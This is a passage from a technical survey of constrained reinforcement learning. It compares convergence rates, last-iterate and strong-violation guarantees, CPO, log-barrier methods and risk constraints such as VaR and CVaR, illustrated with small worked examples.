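With neural networks, CRPO's bounds gain an error term that shrinks like m^(−1/8) in the network's width m, so halving that term requires a network 256 times as wide. Xu and colleagues claimed an advantage over NPG-PD in this setting, because the 2020 analysis of NPG-PD gave only a T^(−1/4) rate for the constraint violation. The 2022 extension of that analysis removed this advantage, with a 1/√T rate for both the optimality gap and the constraint violation, plus its own approximation error.

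In tests on two simple control tasks with two constraints each, CRPO kept the costs close to their limits, while a primal-dual method with a tuned step size tended to enforce the constraints too strictly or too loosely. On Liu and colleagues' random problem, CRPO also met the constraints quickly, but its reward converged more slowly than PMD-PD's. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) applies the multiplier-free approach to long-run averages with uncertain transition probabilities.

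### Long-run averages

For long-run average reward and policies with general parameters, the best rate until recently was T^(−1/5), where T is the number of steps in the environment. *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (Xu, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) improves this to 1/√T for both quantities, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the known lower bound for problems without constraints. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 now takes 10,000 steps instead of 10 billion.

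The algorithm achieves this rate only if it is given the mixing time, the number of steps after which the current state depends little on the starting state. Otherwise the rate is T^(−0.5+ε), and it holds only once T exceeds roughly the mixing time to the power 2/ε. For a mixing time of 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10²⁰ steps. The analysis also assumes that a linear critic approximates the values well and that every policy eventually visits every state.

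Without the last assumption, a mixture can do better than any single policy that depends only on the current state. Suppose an agent can stay in its first state, with reward 1 and cost 1 per step, or leave permanently, with reward and cost 0 from then on, and the budget is 0.3 per step. A policy with a positive chance of leaving at each step eventually leaves, so its long-run average reward is 0, and a policy that never leaves exceeds the budget. A mixture that stays forever with probability 0.3 and otherwise leaves has an expected reward and cost of 0.3 per step, which meets the budget. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, accordingly use mixtures of deterministic policies both as the output of their algorithm and as the standard they compare it with.

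### Deploying the mixture

Lu and colleagues raise two practical objections to mixtures. Every intermediate policy has to be stored in memory, and the constraint holds only on average over the random draw. Memory matters more for larger networks. A run of 10 million steps in batches of 20,000 produces 500 policies, which take up 2 gigabytes if each network has a million parameters and 2 terabytes if each has a billion.

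The random draw is the more serious problem for safety. Lu and colleagues show that NPG-PD's individual policies oscillate on a constrained problem with two actions, as in the ten-step cycle. A mixture of the policies in the ten-step cycle exceeds three times the budget in 30 per cent of its episodes. This is acceptable if the budget limits something that adds up across episodes, such as a monthly energy bill, but not if each episode involves a different person who could be hurt.

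A designer can avoid storing all the policies by picking t at random before training and keeping only πₜ. The expected reward and cost are the same as for the mixture, so the theorems still apply. But the agent then follows that one policy in every episode, and in the ten-step cycle that policy has a 30 per cent chance of being "always fast".

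## Can the final policy itself be guaranteed?

A last-iterate guarantee applies to the single policy π_T that an algorithm returns. For a chosen error ε, π_T must have a reward of at least R⋆ − ε and a cost of at most d + ε, and no earlier policy can offset a violation. Plain primal-dual updates cannot provide this guarantee because they cycle forever even in the two-action example. Researchers have changed either the Lagrangian, so that it has a single solution, or the updates, so that they spiral inwards.

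### Entropy makes the best policy unique

The entropy H(π) measures how random a policy is. It is the expected discounted sum of −log π(aₜ | sₜ), which is zero for a deterministic policy. Entropy regularisation adds it to the Lagrangian with a small weight τ:

L_τ(π, λ) = R(π) + τH(π) − λ(C(π) − d).

In the two-action example, the policy that maximises L_τ is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(1 − λ)/τ)).

Each multiplier now has one best policy, and p falls smoothly from near 1 to near 0 as λ passes 1. The slope of the dual function is d minus the cost of the best policy, so the slope is also unique and the kink at λ = 1 disappears. With τ = 0.1 and a budget of 0.3, the optimal multiplier is 1.085, and the best policy there is p = 0.3.

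The ten-step cycle disappears too. With the same start (λ = 0.005) and step size (0.1), p is 0.67 at step 14, 0.33 at step 24 and 0.31 at step 30. But if τ is below about 0.01, the best policy changes so abruptly near λ = 1 that this step size overshoots and the oscillation returns. A smaller τ therefore requires a smaller step size.

A large τ biases the solution towards randomness. Let π_τ be the best feasible policy once entropy counts. Its reward plus τH(π_τ) is at least R⋆, and with |A| actions no policy's entropy exceeds log|A|/(1 − γ), so

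R⋆ − R(π_τ) ≤ τ log|A| / (1 − γ).

With four actions and γ = 0.99, keeping the loss to at most 1 requires a τ of about 0.007 or less. In the example with a budget of 0.3, the bias is zero because the constraint fixes p. With a budget of 1.2, the agent should always go fast, but at τ = 0.5 it does so only 88 per cent of the time. The constraint does not include entropy, so π_τ stays within budget.

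*A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (Ying, Ding and Lavaei, 2021) uses this smoothness to speed up dual descent. The outer loop updates the multipliers with Nesterov acceleration, a form of momentum, and the inner loop finds a nearly optimal policy for the current multipliers. With τ proportional to ε, the method reaches error ε in about 1/ε² policy updates. For a single constraint, bisection replaces the outer loop. If the best policy for the multiplier at the middle of the search interval is over budget, the optimal multiplier lies in the upper half, and otherwise in the lower half. This version needs only about log²(1/ε) updates.

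Both results assume coverage, meaning that every policy spends at least some minimum share of its time in every state. A starting distribution that includes every state ensures this, but a robot usually starts in one position. The minimum share appears in the denominator of the bound on how fast the dual slope can change. With a million equally likely starting states and γ = 0.99, the guaranteed share is only 10⁻⁸.

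### A penalty on the multiplier

The other player can be regularised as well. Adding (μ/2)λ² to the Lagrangian changes the multiplier update to

λ ← max(0, (1 − ημ)λ + η(C(π) − d)),

so λ decays slightly at every step. The update comes to rest where C(π) − d = μλ, which means that the final policy is over budget by μλ.

The decay damps the swings of a gradually changing policy. In the two-action example with equal step sizes η, each update multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 − ημ + η²), so the swings shrink only if η is smaller than μ. Accuracy requires a small μ, so η must be even smaller.

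In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) regularised both players and proved convergence for a method without an inner loop. Each update shrinks the squared distance to the regularised solution by a factor e^(−ητ), until it reaches a floor of order η/τ. They set τ = μ = ε² to keep the bias small and η = ε⁴ to lower the floor to ε². Each update then shrinks the squared distance by a fraction of order ε⁶, so the method needs about 1/ε⁶ iterations. They also show that a slightly tighter budget makes the final policy fully feasible.

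Entropy regularisation does not help when the policy must be deterministic, because the entropy of such a policy is always zero. Rozada and colleagues instead penalise the squared size of the actions and the squared multiplier, λ², and prove that the policy and multiplier converge to the solution of the regularised problem.

### Optimistic updates

Optimistic methods keep the Lagrangian unchanged and change the direction of each step. Both players follow 2gₖ − gₖ₋₁ instead of the current slope gₖ, which adds the latest change in the slope as a forecast of the next one. When p and λ circle the solution, the slope points along the circle, and the correction bends the path inwards.

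In the two-action example with step sizes of 0.1, where the plain updates spiral outwards, the optimistic updates reduce the distance from the solution by 0.5 per cent per step, or about a quarter per full turn. They approach p = 0.3 and λ = 1 without bias.

Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) show in *ReLOAD* that making only the multiplier optimistic is not enough in general. They would have preferred this approach because the policy could then use any standard algorithm. Apart from clipping, an optimistic multiplier update is the same as PID control with K_P = K_I = η and K_D = 0. In the example, that amount of damping almost exactly cancels the growth of the swings and leaves a cycle.

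ReLOAD therefore uses optimistic updates for both players. Its convergence proof treats the occupancy measure as the policy player's variable, so the Lagrangian is linear in each player's variable. The paper also proves a fast convergence rate, but only under strong monotonicity, a curvature condition that this Lagrangian does not satisfy. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a theory for the version that updates a policy directly.

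That version still worked with neural networks. The agent keeps a copy of its previous value network so it can compute both slopes from the same samples. In one task, a simulated two-legged robot had to walk while keeping its height below a limit. The standard Lagrangian agent usually ended up either lying down or walking upright, depending on when training stopped, while ReLOAD learned to walk on its knees. The standard agent's swings between the two behaviours didn't show in curves averaged over several runs, which looked stable.

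Moskovitz and colleagues then tested ReLOAD on five control tasks, chosen because standard agents oscillate on them, with eight random seeds. ReLOAD's final score was higher than those of plain updates, PID control and a fixed multiplier. The score is reward minus a weighted penalty for exceeding the constraint limit, so an agent can score high and still violate the constraint.

Ding and colleagues proved that an optimistic method that updates the policy directly needs only about log²(1/ε) iterations, provided that the agent can start in every state and that all optimal policies visit any given state equally often. But the constants can be enormous. For 20 equally likely starting states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and a slack of 1, and with an unspecified constant in the theorem set to 1, the theorem requires more than 10²¹ iterations to guarantee that the squared distance halves. Their experiment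 converged far sooner, so the bound is a poor guide to actual speed.

### Dual descent with a rough inner loop

Lu and colleagues first remove the coverage assumption and then the accurate inner loop. Their algorithm repeats three steps for T rounds:

1. Starting from the previous policy, take K policy steps on the reward r − λₜc plus the entropy bonus. The result is πₜ.
2. Measure the excess cost C(πₜ) − d.
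3. Set λₜ₊₁ = (1 − βμ)λₜ + β(C(πₜ) − d), where β is the multiplier's step size, and clip it to a range that depends on the slack.

After the last round, the algorithm keeps the final multiplier, or the average of all multipliers if μ = 0. It then restarts from the initial policy, takes J policy steps with this multiplier fixed, and returns the resulting policy. Averaging multipliers doesn't cause the difficulties described earlier for averaging policies, because each constraint's multiplier is a single number.

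The policy step is an entropy-regularised version of the natural policy gradient. With the largest permitted step size it becomes

πₖ₊₁(a | s) ∝ exp( Q(s, a) / τ ),

where Q(s, a) is the priced reward and entropy bonus that the agent expects after taking action a in state s and then following πₖ. In the two-action example with γ = 0, a single step gives the exact best policy, so the run with τ = 0.1 above already follows this algorithm.

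The returned policy comes from the extra J steps, not from the training run. Ding and colleagues drew this distinction in 2023, arguing that convergence of the training policies also shows that the whole run is stable. In Lu and colleagues' method the two policies should be close, because their proof bounds how far πₜ lags behind the best policy for λₜ.

### Why one policy step can be enough

When γ is positive, one policy step does not reach the best policy. But β is small, so the best policy moves only slightly between rounds, and a policy that starts near it stays near it.

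Lu and colleagues measure the lag by Φₜ, which combines the errors in Q and in the logarithms of the action probabilities. For K = 1 and one constraint, they prove

Φₜ₊₁ ≤ ((1 + γ)/2) ( Φₜ + 2|λₜ₊₁ − λₜ| / (1 − γ)² ).

At γ = 0.9, each policy step removes at least 5 per cent of the lag, while the change in λ adds to it. If that addition is constant, the lag settles at no more than 19 times the addition per round. (The text puts the change in λ at order βμ, but the update rule gives order β. The step sizes in the theorems are small enough for the larger value.)

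A rough calculation, ignoring constants and logarithms, reproduces the rates. Setting τ = μ = ε keeps the bias below ε. An error in λ changes the policy by up to 1/τ times as much, so λ must be accurate to ε². Errors in the measured slope accumulate in λ to 1/μ times their size, so the slope must be accurate to ε³. The multiplier needs about 1/(βμ) rounds to converge.

- With an accurate inner loop, the slope error is negligible. Smoothness limits β to about τ = ε, which gives 1/ε² rounds.
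- With one policy step per round, the slope error is about β/τ. Setting this to ε³ gives β = ε⁴ and 1/ε⁵ rounds.
- After a good start, the slope error is about (β/τ)². This allows β = ε^2.5 and gives 1/ε^3.5 rounds.

A good start means solving for the best policy at the first multiplier before changing λ, which takes about log(1/ε) policy steps. Close to the best policy, each policy step squares the error instead of reducing it by a fixed percentage. With K policy steps per multiplier update, the slope error is (β/τ)^(2^K) and the number of rounds becomes 1/ε^(2 + 3/2^K). The exponent is 3.5 for K = 1, 2.75 for K = 2 and 2.375 for K = 3, and it approaches 2, the exponent for dual descent, as K grows. A few policy steps per update therefore give most of the benefit of an accurate inner loop.

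### How the guarantees compare

Lu and colleagues compare their rates with earlier work, including three papers whose methods also return a single policy. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) studies episodes of a fixed length. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) regularises only the multiplier. *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2024) regularises both players and allows general policy parameterisations. The rates given below for these three papers are those Lu and colleagues report.

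The third column sets ε = 0.01 and ignores constants and logarithmic factors, except where the rate itself is logarithmic.

| Method | Policy-gradient evaluations | At ε = 0.01 | Constraints | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues, accelerated | 1/ε² | 10⁴ | several | coverage, accurate inner loop |
| Ying and colleagues, bisection | log²(1/ε) | 21 | one | coverage, accurate inner loop |
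| Moskovitz and colleagues | no rate | – | several | proof for occupancy measures |
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | 1/ε⁶ | 10¹² | one | every action keeps a minimum probability |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | log²(1/ε) | 21 | one | coverage, unique optimal visiting frequencies |
| Müller and colleagues | 1/ε¹⁰ | 10²⁰ | several | fixed-length episodes |
| Montenegro and colleagues | 1/ε² | 10⁴ | several | coverage, possibly unbounded constants |
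| Mondal and Aggarwal | 1/ε⁴ | 10⁸ | one | every parameter direction changes the policy |
| Lu and colleagues, dual descent | 1/ε² | 10⁴ | several | accurate inner loop |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy step | 1/ε⁵ | 10¹⁰ | several | none beyond Slater |
| Lu and colleagues, one step, good start | 1/ε^3.5 | 10⁷ | several | accurate solution at the first multiplier |

The preprint's comparison table differs from the earlier papers in several places. It gives log(1/ε) for the bisection and optimistic methods, where the papers prove log²(1/ε). It lists Ding and colleagues' regularised method as needing coverage, but their theorem assumes only Slater's condition, and they state that the method does not need an exploratory starting distribution. The preprint also lists their results as limited to one constraint, although they analyse one for simplicity and say that the algorithms and theory extend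 to several.

Lu and colleagues claim the fastest last-iterate rate for a primal-dual method without coverage, and these corrections do not affect that claim. Going from 1/ε⁶ to 1/ε^3.5 is a 100,000-fold reduction at ε = 0.01.

The third column is useful only for comparing exponents. At γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, the dual descent theorem limits the step size for the multiplier λ to about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Excess cost is at most 100, so λ moves by at most 2 × 10⁻⁶ per round and takes at least 500,000 rounds to rise from 0 to 1. The table entry of 10⁴ is therefore too low by a factor of at least 50.

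Lu et al. compared their method with five others, including ReLOAD and the methods of Ying et al., Ding et al. and Müller et al., on small problems with finitely many states. They tuned all six by grid search. Their own method converged fastest and did not oscillate. It took 50 preparatory steps at the first multiplier, then one policy step per round.

### From tables to large networks

Most of these theorems assume a separate parameter for every state-action pair. Lu and colleagues extend theirs to log-linear policies, where a fixed list of features describes each pair and the agent learns one weight per feature. The algorithm approximates Q by a weighted sum of the features. The rate of 1/ε^3.5 still holds if some weighted sum is always within about ε⁴ of Q at every pair, and if the regression that finds the weights has a squared error within about ε⁸ of the best possible. At ε = 0.01,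 the first condition requires an error of at most about 10⁻⁸ on values that can reach 100 or more.

They present this as a weaker requirement than the ε⁸ in Ding and colleagues' theorem, but that ε⁸ limits a mean squared error, whose square root is also ε⁴. The newer condition is stricter in one respect, because it limits the worst error over all state-action pairs rather than the average.

Its advantage is that it does not depend on which states the policy visits. Lu and colleagues fit the weights on a small fixed set of pairs, chosen so that their features represent all the others. With 100 features, 5,050 pairs are enough. The agent must estimate Q at each pair, which usually requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state. By contrast, Mondal and Aggarwal's condition on the parameters fails for log-linear policies, according to a result that Lu and colleagues cite.

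Even the log-linear theorem does not cover neural networks, because their features change during training. Errors in the critic are another obstacle. In the analysis of the policy step, an error of size e in the estimated Q can grow to about 2e/(1 − γ)² in the value of the resulting policy. At γ = 0.99 this is 20,000e, so a critic error of 0.01 allows an error of 200 in the policy's value, twice the largest possible total reward.

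The 500-batch run described earlier updates the multiplier 500 times, far fewer than any of the polynomial rates would require at ε = 0.01. Lu and colleagues leave tests on large control tasks and an analysis of general function approximation to future work.

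## Can the constraint hold while the agent is still learning?

A guarantee for the final policy does not cover the policies the agent follows while learning. A controller that learns to dose an anaesthetic during real operations exposes patients to every policy it tries. A designer can ask for four levels of protection, and the stronger ones usually require more knowledge in advance. Here πₖ is the policy the agent follows in episode k.

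| Guarantee | Condition on cost | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly feasible final policy | C(π) ≤ d + ε | that some policy is feasible |
| Strictly feasible final policy | C(π) ≤ d | the slack, or enough data to estimate it |
| Small total violation | the sum of all overruns grows more slowly than the number of episodes | for most primal-dual methods, the slack |
| No violation in any episode | C(πₖ) ≤ d for every k | a safe policy to start from |

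Even the last guarantee covers only expected cost, so a single episode can still go over budget.

### The price of strict feasibility

In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári work out how much data the two guarantees for the final policy require. Their agent has a simulator that can start from any state-action pair. The agent samples the same number of next states from each pair, estimates a model from the samples, runs dual descent on that model and returns a mixture of the resulting policies.

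The number of samples an algorithm needs is its sample complexity. With S states and A actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it is

SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) for relaxed feasibility, where the cost may be up to d + ε,

SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ζ²ε²) for strict feasibility, where the cost may not exceed d.

In both cases the reward must be within ε of R⋆. Here ζ is the largest slack of any policy. The relaxed bound is the same as for an unconstrained problem. Vaswani and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches the strict bound, so no algorithm can do substantially better on the hardest problems.

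The extra factor comes from budget tightening, or training with a budget of d − Δ so that errors in the estimated cost do not push the true cost above d. Lowering the budget by Δ reduces the reward by at most about λ⋆Δ, and λ⋆ can be as large as 1/((1 − γ)ζ). Keeping this loss below ε therefore requires a Δ of about ε(1 − γ)ζ, and the cost estimates must be at least that accurate. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so this accuracy requires 1/((1 − γ)ζ)² times as much data.

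A variant of the two-action example shows how severe this can be. Let "fast" have reward 1 and cost 0.31, and "slow" reward 0 and cost 0.29, with the budget still at 0.3. The best feasible policy has p = 0.5 and reward 0.5, and the slack is 0.01 because even "always slow" has cost 0.29. Each 0.001 taken off the budget loses 0.05 of reward. If each cost measurement is either 0 or 1, getting the standard error down to 0.001 takes about 210,000 measurements, whereas 84 are enough for 0.05. Relaxed feasibility with ε = 0.05 is much easier to achieve, since even "always fast" satisfies it.

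The next table applies the general bounds to a problem with 100 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1.

| Slack per step | Slack ζ on the discounted total | Samples, relaxed | Samples, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 10⁸ | 4 × 10⁸ |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 10⁸ | 10¹² |

Not knowing the slack is a minor problem by comparison. Vaswani and colleagues show that SA/((1 − γ)³ζ²) additional samples are enough to estimate it to within a factor of two. In the last row, this is 10⁸ samples, a ten-thousandth of the total.

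The strict guarantee applies only to the mixture, not to each policy in it. For several constraints, *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) defines the slack as the largest margin by which a single policy can satisfy all of them at once. For long-run averages, Wei and colleagues find the same dependence on 1/(ε²ζ²).

A simulator that can start from any state does little to reduce the number of samples needed. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives sample bounds of SAH³/ε² for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility when the agent learns only from the states it reaches in episodes of H steps. These bounds have the same form as those for a simulator, with H in place of 1/(1 − γ).

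### Why signed sums hide violations

Sample complexity does not count the damage done while collecting the samples. For that, researchers add up errors over all K episodes. Regret is the total reward shortfall, and cumulative violation is the total excess cost:

Σ (R⋆ − R(πₖ)) and Σ (C(πₖ) − d).

If cumulative regret and cumulative constraint violation both grow more slowly than the number of episodes K, their per-episode averages go to zero. But both sums include negative terms, so an episode that satisfies the constraint with room to spare can offset one that violates it. Strong regret and strong violation prevent this cancellation by replacing each negative term with zero.

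If an agent in the original two-action example alternates between p = 0.6 and p = 0, both signed sums are exactly zero after every second episode, as if it had learned perfectly. But its strong violation after a million episodes is 150,000, because it exceeded the budget by 0.3 in half of them. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* gives the example of a vehicle, where driving very carefully in the next episode does not make up for hitting a wall in this one.

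Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) analysed both kinds of sum for four algorithms in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*. Two of the algorithms solve a linear program before each episode. They are optimistic, meaning that the agent plans with a favourable model among those consistent with the data so far. Rarely tried actions then look attractive, so the agent tests them. The chosen policy meets the budget in the optimistic model, so its real overrun is at most the model's error along the states it visits. That error shrinks roughly like 1/√k, which gives strong regret and strong violation of order √K.

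Efroni and colleagues could bound only the signed sums for the other two algorithms, which use multipliers. The estimation errors shrink in the same way, but λ can overshoot even when the model is accurate. They left open whether a Lagrangian method could achieve a strong bound. The question matters because linear programming is practical only for small problems.

### Starting from a safe policy

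None of these algorithms prevents violations altogether. Without prior knowledge, no algorithm could, because an agent cannot know that an untried action is unsafe.

If the agent starts with a known safe policy, then with high probability it can keep every episode's policy within budget, and regret is still of order √K. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) show this in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*. Their agent follows the safe policy until it has measured that policy's cost well enough. From then on, it picks the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of reward among those whose pessimistic estimate of cost is within budget.

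The method can explore because it can randomise. Suppose the agent knows that "slow" costs nothing and "fast" costs at most 1, and the true cost of "fast" is 0.5. With a budget of 0.3, it can safely choose "fast" with probability p = 0.3 from the start. Once it has enough data to bound the cost of "fast" at 0.6, it can raise p to 0.5, and p approaches the optimum of 0.6 as the estimate improves. If "slow" cost 0.29 instead, the agent could start only at p = 0.014, so it would rarely try "fast" and would learn its cost very slowly. Accordingly, the regret bound is inversely proportional to the safe policy's slack, the gap between its cost and the budget.

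Efroni and colleagues deliberately allowed violations. In their view, algorithms that must never do worse than a baseline policy have strong guarantees but are too conservative to perform well in practice.

Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, which is primal-dual, assumes the designer knows how much slack is available but not which policy achieves it. It tightens the budget in episode k by a margin that shrinks roughly like 1/√k, and the total violation stays below a constant however long the agent runs. That constant can be huge. For 20 states, 4 actions, episodes of 10 steps and a slack of 1, the prescribed margin exceeds the slack for more than 300 billion episodes, during which no policy can meet the tightened budget. The total is also a signed sum, in which episodes under budget offset episodes over it, so bounding it does not rule out oscillation.

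### Strong guarantees for primal-dual methods

In 2024, Müller and colleagues answered the open question by combining the regularised updates described earlier with optimistic estimates, which let the agent learn an unknown model. Their algorithm's strong regret and strong violation are both of order K^0.93.

A bound on strong violation limits how many episodes can be unsafe. If the total violation over K episodes is at most K^0.93 (the exact exponent is 13/14), at most K^0.93/ε episodes can exceed the budget by ε or more. The share of such episodes therefore goes to zero as K grows, but extremely slowly. Halving the bound on the average overrun takes 2¹⁴, or about 16,000, times as many episodes.

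The method did better than this in practice. Müller and colleagues tested it on random problems with 5 states, 5 actions and 5 steps. They chose costs that conflicted with the reward because the constraint is otherwise too easy to satisfy. The ordinary primal-dual algorithm kept oscillating, and a larger learning rate made the swings faster but not smaller. The regularised version settled down. The ordinary algorithm still scored better on signed regret, so that measure can be misleading. The plots use tuned settings because the benefit takes many episodes to appear with the settings from the theorem.

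Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, compare this result with several others in a table that ignores constants and logarithms. An augmented-Lagrangian method from 2023 reached √K but needs a known safe policy. In 2024, Kitamura and others lowered the exponent for a regularised method to 6/7. Two groups, led by Stradi and by Zhu, reached √K in 2025 without a last-iterate guarantee.

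| Method | Strong regret | Strong violation | Violation at K = 1,000,000 | Last-iterate guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programs | K^(1/2) | K^(1/2) | 1,000 | no |
| Stradi and others; Zhu and others | K^(1/2) | K^(1/2) | 1,000 | no |
| Müller and colleagues | K^0.93 | K^0.93 | 380,000 | yes |
| Kitamura and others | K^(6/7) | K^(6/7) | 139,000 | yes |
| Zuo and colleagues | K^(5/6) | nearly constant | – | yes |

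Zuo and colleagues combine regularisation with a shrinking safety margin. The margin alone would not be enough if the agent's cost kept swinging. For example, with a budget of 0.3 and a target of 0.25, a cost that alternates between 0.05 and 0.45 averages under budget but exceeds it by 0.15 in every second episode. Regularisation shrinks these swings, and Zuo and colleagues set the margin to shrink no faster than the remaining error. Once the margin covers the error in each episode, new violations stop accumulating.

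The drawback is a weaker guarantee on reward. With a strong regret of K^(5/6), halving the bound on the average reward shortfall takes 64 times as many episodes, compared with 4 times for √K. The algorithm doesn't need a safe policy, but the designer needs at least a lower bound on the slack, because the algorithm uses it to cap the multipliers.

A last-iterate guarantee does not by itself limit strong violation, because a good policy at the end does not imply a strong regret bound. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that a small error in every sufficiently late policy would imply such a bound.

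### Constrained Policy Optimization

The algorithms so far need a table of states. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted to keep neural-network policies within budget throughout training. Instead of carrying a multiplier from one update to the next, CPO solves a small constrained problem at each update. The new policy π must maximise the expected reward advantage subject to two limits. Its average statistical distance from πₖ may not exceed δ, and its predicted cost must be within budget:

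C(πₖ) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d.

The expectation uses the new policy's actions but the old policy's states, because the agent has data only for states the old policy visited. With a single state the prediction is exact, so in the two-action example CPO can raise p to 0.3 and stay there. It doesn't overshoot because it has no lagging multiplier.

CPO's cost prediction can be too low when actions change which states the agent reaches. In the earlier two-door example, now with a cost of 1 for passing both doors, the expected cost at p = q = 0.5 is 0.25. If the agent raises both probabilities to 0.6, CPO predicts a cost of 0.35, because it counts visits to the second door at the old rate. The true cost is 0.36, which would exceed a budget of 0.35.

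Achiam and colleagues bound the error. After an update,

C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²,

where ε_C is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy's actions in any state. At γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 1, the permitted overrun is 1,400, although no discounted total can exceed 100 if the cost per step is at most 1. Reducing the overrun to 1 would require δ to be about 5 × 10⁻⁹. A version that penalises distance from the old policy would keep every policy feasible after a feasible start, but Achiam and colleagues rejected it because its steps are too small when γ is close to 1. The paper claims both "near-constraint satisfaction" and constraint satisfaction throughout training. For the algorithm that people actually run, the theorem supports only the weaker claim.

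The theorem also assumes exact advantages and costs. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends the analysis, notes that neither its bounds nor CPO's account for errors in estimating them. Later trust-region methods add corrective steps. In *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), for example, if no feasible update exists, the agent takes a recovery step aimed only at lowering the cost. It also shortens any step that appears to break the constraint. These checks still rely on estimates, and CPO's large overruns in Safety Gym show how inaccurate such estimates can be.

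CPO does have advantages, since it needs neither a known slack nor a tuned learning rate for the multiplier, and it responds to a violation in the next update. In the original tests, it enforced constraints on simulated walking robots whose policies had thousands of parameters.

### Log barriers

A log-barrier method keeps the agent away from the limit by making the objective fall steeply near it. With one constraint, the agent maximises

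R(π) + η log(d − C(π)),

where η is a small positive constant. The logarithm goes to minus infinity as the cost approaches the budget. The gradient is that of an ordinary Lagrangian with the multiplier

η / (d − C(π)),

so the price of cost depends only on the current policy and rises without limit as the room runs out. In the two-action example the solution is p = 0.3 − η, where this price is exactly 1, the optimal multiplier. The agent always leaves a little of the budget unused, and a smaller η leaves less.

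Taking safe steps is the hard part. With η = 0.01 and p = 0.2, a step size of 0.1 raises p to 0.29, but a step size of 0.2 raises it to 0.38, well over the limit. So steps must shrink near the limit. Measurement errors also matter more there. If the agent is 0.01 below the limit and the measurement may be off by 0.005, the estimated multiplier can be anywhere from two-thirds to twice its true value.

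*Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, with high probability, every policy a log-barrier method tries during learning satisfies the constraints. However, it proves convergence only to a stationary point, where small changes to the policy no longer help. In *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2023) extend this result by proving that the last policy's reward is near-optimal, up to an error that depends on how well the network can represent good policies. Their result does not require a simulator that can start from any state, but it assumes a relaxed form of the condition that changing the parameters in any direction changes the policy.

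Ni and Kamgarpour's method takes about 1/ε⁶ samples. The best comparable primal-dual method takes 1/ε⁴ but guarantees zero violation only on average. At ε = 0.01, staying safe during learning therefore takes about 10,000 times as much data. Much of that data is needed to measure costs precisely. At γ = 0.99, with costs of size at most 1, the bound they use requires over 400,000 episodes to measure one policy's cost to within 0.5 with 99 per cent confidence.

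A barrier method also cannot start from a policy that is over budget, because the logarithm is undefined there. A primal-dual method can, because λ rises until the cost falls. If the agent trains in a simulator, the designer can use a primal-dual method, tighten the budget and check the policy before deployment, so the barrier method's extra samples bring little benefit. On a real system, the primal-dual method still needs fewer samples, but they include violations that the designer wants to avoid.

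## What does a constraint on risk add to one on the average?

Even the strictest guarantee discussed so far, no violation in any episode, limits only a policy's expected cost. Suppose that under one policy, the total cost of an episode, Z, is 0 with probability 0.90, 10 with probability 0.08 and 100 with probability 0.02. Its average is 2.8, which meets a budget of 3. A second policy, which costs exactly 2.8 in every episode, also meets it. If a cost of 100 means a crash, a designer would accept only the second policy. But a budget on the average can't rule out the first policy without ruling out the second, because their averages are equal.

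### Value-at-risk and chance constraints

The value-at-risk (VaR) of a cost Z at level α is the smallest z for which P(Z ≤ z) ≥ α. In the example, the cost is at most 0 with probability 0.90 and at most 10 with probability 0.98, so VaR at level 0.95 is 10.

A chance constraint limits the probability of passing a given cost:

P(Z > d) ≤ 1 − α.

Requiring VaR at level α to be at most d is the same as requiring P(Z ≤ d) ≥ α. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) recommends this kind of limit when there is a well-defined failure, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. Its version also counts a cost of exactly d as a failure, which can matter when costs take only a few values. With d = 10, the example fails 2 per cent of the time if only costs above d count as failures, and 10 per cent if a cost of exactly d counts too.

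A chance constraint does not depend on how bad the failures are, so once an episode is past the limit, any further cost does not affect it. If the worst cost rises from 100 to 1,000, VaR at 0.95 stays at 10, although the average rises to 20.8.

### Conditional value-at-risk

The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α is the average cost over the worst 1 − α share of outcomes. At α = 0.95, the worst 5 per cent consists of the 2 per cent of episodes that cost 100 and another 3 per cent that cost 10:

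(0.02 × 100 + 0.03 × 10) / 0.05 = 46.

| Worst cost | Average | VaR at 0.95 | CVaR at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8 | 10 | 46 |
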